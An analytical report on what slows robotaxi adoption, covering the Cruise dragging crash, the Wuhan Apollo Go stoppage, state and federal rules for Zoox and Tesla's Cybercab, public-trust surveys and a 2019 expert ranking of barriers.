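On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. It then classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, as it was programmed to do in such cases, dragging her about 20 feet before it stopped again.

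California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. When Cruise staff met the department the day after the crash, they played a video of it but did not mention the dragging. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then.

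Using the vehicle's logs, the engineers could see within hours what the car had done, and they later traced its behavior to the wrong classification of the impact. The regulator lacked a clear view because of what people at Cruise chose to say, so better tracing tools would not have helped. The driving error was a testing problem, since a scenario with a person under the car would have exposed it, but few test teams would have thought of one.

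Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and never resumed them on any scale. General Motors, its owner, ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Losing the permits must have increased both the time and the money needed. The regulators lost trust in Cruise rather than in the technology. Waymo, which operated in the same city under the same regulators, kept its permits and received permission to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco peninsula five months after the crash.

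### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, some 80 to 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The article attributes this to a lost connection to the company's cloud platform, which triggered each car's emergency rule to stop where it was. Some drivers behind them could not stop in time and hit them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the emergency button in the car did not help. Police reported no injuries.

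Apollo Go suspended its service across the city the next day. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities also stopped authorising new robotaxis for several months. The freeze affected companies that had nothing to do with the failure. Momenta, for example, received a licence to test in Shenzhen only after the freeze ended in July, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026).

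The cars returned to Wuhan in August, mostly on suburban roads away from the crowded centre. By early September Baidu had not published the exact cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). City officials may have seen information that the public did not.

This episode is the best evidence that such weaknesses delay adoption. It involved unexpected behaviour, a cause that outsiders could not check, four months without service in what had been Apollo Go's largest driverless area, and delays for other companies. Apollo Go still kept growing elsewhere, with driverless rides in Shenzhen rising by about 170 per cent from the second quarter to the third.

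The fault was also fairly easy to test for, since an engineer can disconnect a car from the cloud on a test track and watch it stop. The stop would probably have looked acceptable, because stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet road. The danger came from a hundred cars stopping together on ring roads, which a scenario with a single ego vehicle cannot show. The new Chinese standard requires the car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself.

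### Texas and the emergency crews

Texas used to let companies run driverless cars without a state permit. A 2025 law changed this, and new regulations followed in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. The regulations require a licence and a plan for dealing with emergencies, and they strengthen the state's oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

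The problem here was that firefighters and ambulance crews could not predict or influence the vehicles' behaviour. A crew can wave a human driver out of the way, but it may not know whether a robotaxi will respond to the gesture, or whom to call if it doesn't. An emergency plan tells crews whom to call, but it doesn't make the software easier to test. The rules have not made operators leave. Waymo was serving Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in September, more than two months after the new rules were reported.

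### Zoox, the Cybercab and the missing pedals

Federal vehicle standards are written for vehicles with human drivers. One requires a foot control for the brakes, but Zoox's vehicle has no driving controls. Zoox first certified that the vehicle met the standards anyway, then withdrew the claim after NHTSA investigated. In July 2026 the agency granted Zoox a two-year exemption for commercial service with up to 2,500 vehicles a year, Reason magazine reports. It was the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger service.

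The delay was mainly legal. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and even perfectly transparent software would not have removed that need. Waymo's cars keep these controls, so the cap does not apply to them. Safety evidence may still have influenced how readily NHTSA granted the exemption.

Tesla chose to certify the Cybercab itself. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles on the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath, covering the brake pedal, the mirrors and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but *Tesla Swears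 Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential.

The audit is about whether the car complies with equipment rules, so neither a clear yes nor a clear no would show whether the software drives well. The visibility problem for outsiders here concerns Tesla's legal reasoning. The audit has not stopped deployment so far, and in October Tesla still aimed to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

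NHTSA is separately considering a petitioner's allegation that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened its review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. Better evidence about the software would directly help with that decision. The three videos can show only that some cars didn't slow down. With speed and location logs from the whole fleet, NHTSA could determine within days whether the cars slow down in school zones.

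The legal obstacle may also disappear before the technical ones. NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). If the new standards remove the need for pedals, the cap on exempted vehicles will matter much less, and any remaining delays for Zoox or Tesla will have some other cause.

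### Other road users

Pedestrians seem to care more about how a car moves than about whether it has a driver. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a human driver inside a car seat costume, so that the car looked empty, and watched 67 people encounter it at a crossing and a traffic circle. People who noticed that nobody was driving still crossed without trouble, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. The study is small, and people who meet robotaxis every day may behave differently, for instance by stepping out more boldly because they expect the car to stop.

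Emergency crews have more trouble with driverless cars, because their work depends on other drivers not driving as they normally would. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, including cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked fire engines. The figure comes from crews' own reports and doesn't include a comparison with human drivers, who also get in the way.

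A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had an effect much like that of the failure in Wuhan. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the requests piled up. Suppose (with invented figures) that 100 cars each send one request at once, and five people answer them in 30 seconds each. The last car then waits ten minutes in the junction. A car that sent the only request would wait just 30 seconds, so a tester who studied single cars would have found the behaviour slightly slow but safe.

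California has responded with rules that make the cars easier for a fire crew to control without requiring anyone to understand the software. A law in force since July 2026 requires operators to provide a voice link between the vehicle and remote staff. It also lets emergency officials declare an area closed, after which the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass that notice on to the state.

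### Public trust

In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults in November 2021, 63 per cent said they would not want to ride in a driverless car. Asked about widespread use, 44 per cent thought it would be bad for society and 26 per cent thought it would be good.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys roughly 1,000 people about their fear of self-driving vehicles. The share who were afraid was 78 per cent in 2017, 55 per cent in 2022, 68 per cent in 2023, 66 per cent in January 2024 and 61 per cent in early 2025. In the 2025 survey, only 13 per cent said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. With samples of this size, differences of three or four points may be due to chance.

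The big rise in public fear came between 2022 and 2023, before the Cruise crash, and the survey three months after the crash found no increase. If visible failures drove public fear, it should have risen after the crash, though a national survey may miss a change of mood in San Francisco.

These surveys also don't ask why people are afraid. Someone who knows nothing about software testing may distrust the car because they have seen a video of a crash or because they like to be in control. The results show that trust is low, but they don't link this to observability or testability. Low national trust also limits a robotaxi service less than it would a carmaker, because the service needs only enough willing riders in the cities where it operates, and people can try it once without buying a car.

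### A ranking from 2019

Raj, Kumar and Bansal (2019), in *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study Barriers to the Adoption*, tried to rank the obstacles. They took ten barriers from the literature and asked American experts to rate how strongly each influenced the other nine, from "no influence" to "very high". They contacted 55 people in late 2018, and 18 replied.

Their method, called DEMATEL, also counts indirect influence. If high manufacturing costs put off customers, and a lack of customers makes regulators less keen to write rules, then cost affects regulation even if no expert linked the two directly. In the standard version, the analyst averages the answers into a table N, scales it down and adds up chains of every length:

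T = N + N² + N³ + … = N(I − N)⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix. For each barrier, R is the total influence it has on the others, and C is the total influence it receives from them. R + C measures how prominent the barrier is, and R − C shows whether it is more a cause or an effect.

| Barrier | Prominence (R + C) | Net influence (R − C) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of customer acceptance | 1.175 | −0.209 |
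| Lack of standards | 0.900 | 0.102 |
| Absence of regulation and certification | 0.850 | −0.012 |
| Unclear accountability | 0.714 | 0.093 |
| Inadequate infrastructure | 0.708 | 0.088 |
| Manufacturing cost | 0.695 | 0.134 |
| Reduced security and privacy | 0.590 | 0.040 |
| Induced travel | 0.541 | −0.173 |
| Social inequity | 0.494 | −0.068 |
| Loss of employment | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Customer acceptance ranked first among the barriers, but it was also the one that the others influenced most. This is almost true by definition, since customer acceptance is a large part of adoption. Manufacturing cost had the strongest net influence. When Raj and colleagues gave more or less weight to experts with long experience, acceptance stayed first or joint first every time. However, that check used the same 18 experts, and their listed affiliations include no company that develops driving software.

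The ranking's main weakness as evidence about testability is that the experts could not have ranked testability first, because it was not on the list of ten barriers. The list includes neither the possibility that the software might not drive well enough nor the possibility that nobody can test whether it does. "Lack of standards" refers mostly to communication between vehicles. The nearest item is the absence of regulation and certification, which includes the lack of agreed safety norms.

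The experts also gave their answers before any company ran a large driverless service, so they had to guess what would hold one back. Researchers making a new ranking could ask the officials who issue permits and the insurers who set premiums which missing evidence has delayed a decision, then check their answers against the record of those decisions.

### Cost, liability, vehicle rules and demand

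Cost explains much of the pace of adoption. Waymo has raised $5 billion in debt and will use some of it to buy vehicles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, about twice as many as it had in October. General Motors gave up on Cruise partly because of the cost of expanding. But the weaknesses in testability, observability and predictability add to costs too. Test fleets, simulation and remote staff are expensive, and a company would need less of each if it could show more cheaply that its software was safe.

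Liability was fourth in the 2019 ranking and seems less of an obstacle for robotaxis today. The company that operates the car usually also controls the software, so it is clear who an injured person can claim from. Insurers can price the risk from past claims, as in the Swiss Re study of Waymo, without examining the software. A new company has no such record, so an insurer has to rely on the company's tests or charge more to cover the uncertainty. Weak testability should therefore raise premiums most for small companies and new types of vehicle. The manufacturer Paccar may have been similarly cautious when it asked for an observer in Aurora's lorries.

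Vehicle rules are decisive for Zoox and possibly for the Cybercab, but irrelevant to cars with ordinary controls.

Whether demand limits adoption is harder to judge. Waymo's California rides reached a record in September after a slow summer, but nearly half of the miles its cars drive there are without a passenger. Some empty driving is unavoidable because cars have to reach the next rider, and a company that has just added cars may have more of it. Waymo also plans to have five times as many vehicles, which would be strange if demand were the main limit. For private cars, the evidence suggests that demand is the main limit, since Mercedes had an approved product that few people bought.

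On this evidence, the weaknesses do not block adoption, but particular companies have lost permission to operate because of them, Baidu for months and Cruise for good. They also affect where a service can run. Apollo Go had to restart in Wuhan's suburbs, and operators in Texas must plan for emergencies before they get a licence. The weaknesses probably slow expansion too, because a developer has to gather more evidence for each new ODD. Evidence from Phoenix, for example, is of little use for judging how a car drives in snow. Waymo's habit of opening one area at a time fits this explanation. However, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in late October, which suggests that the extra evidence needed near existing service areas can be modest.

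A shortage of vehicles would produce much the same pattern. If Waymo gets the 20,000 vehicles planned for 2027 and still keeps most of them in the cities it knows best, a shortage can no longer be the reason.
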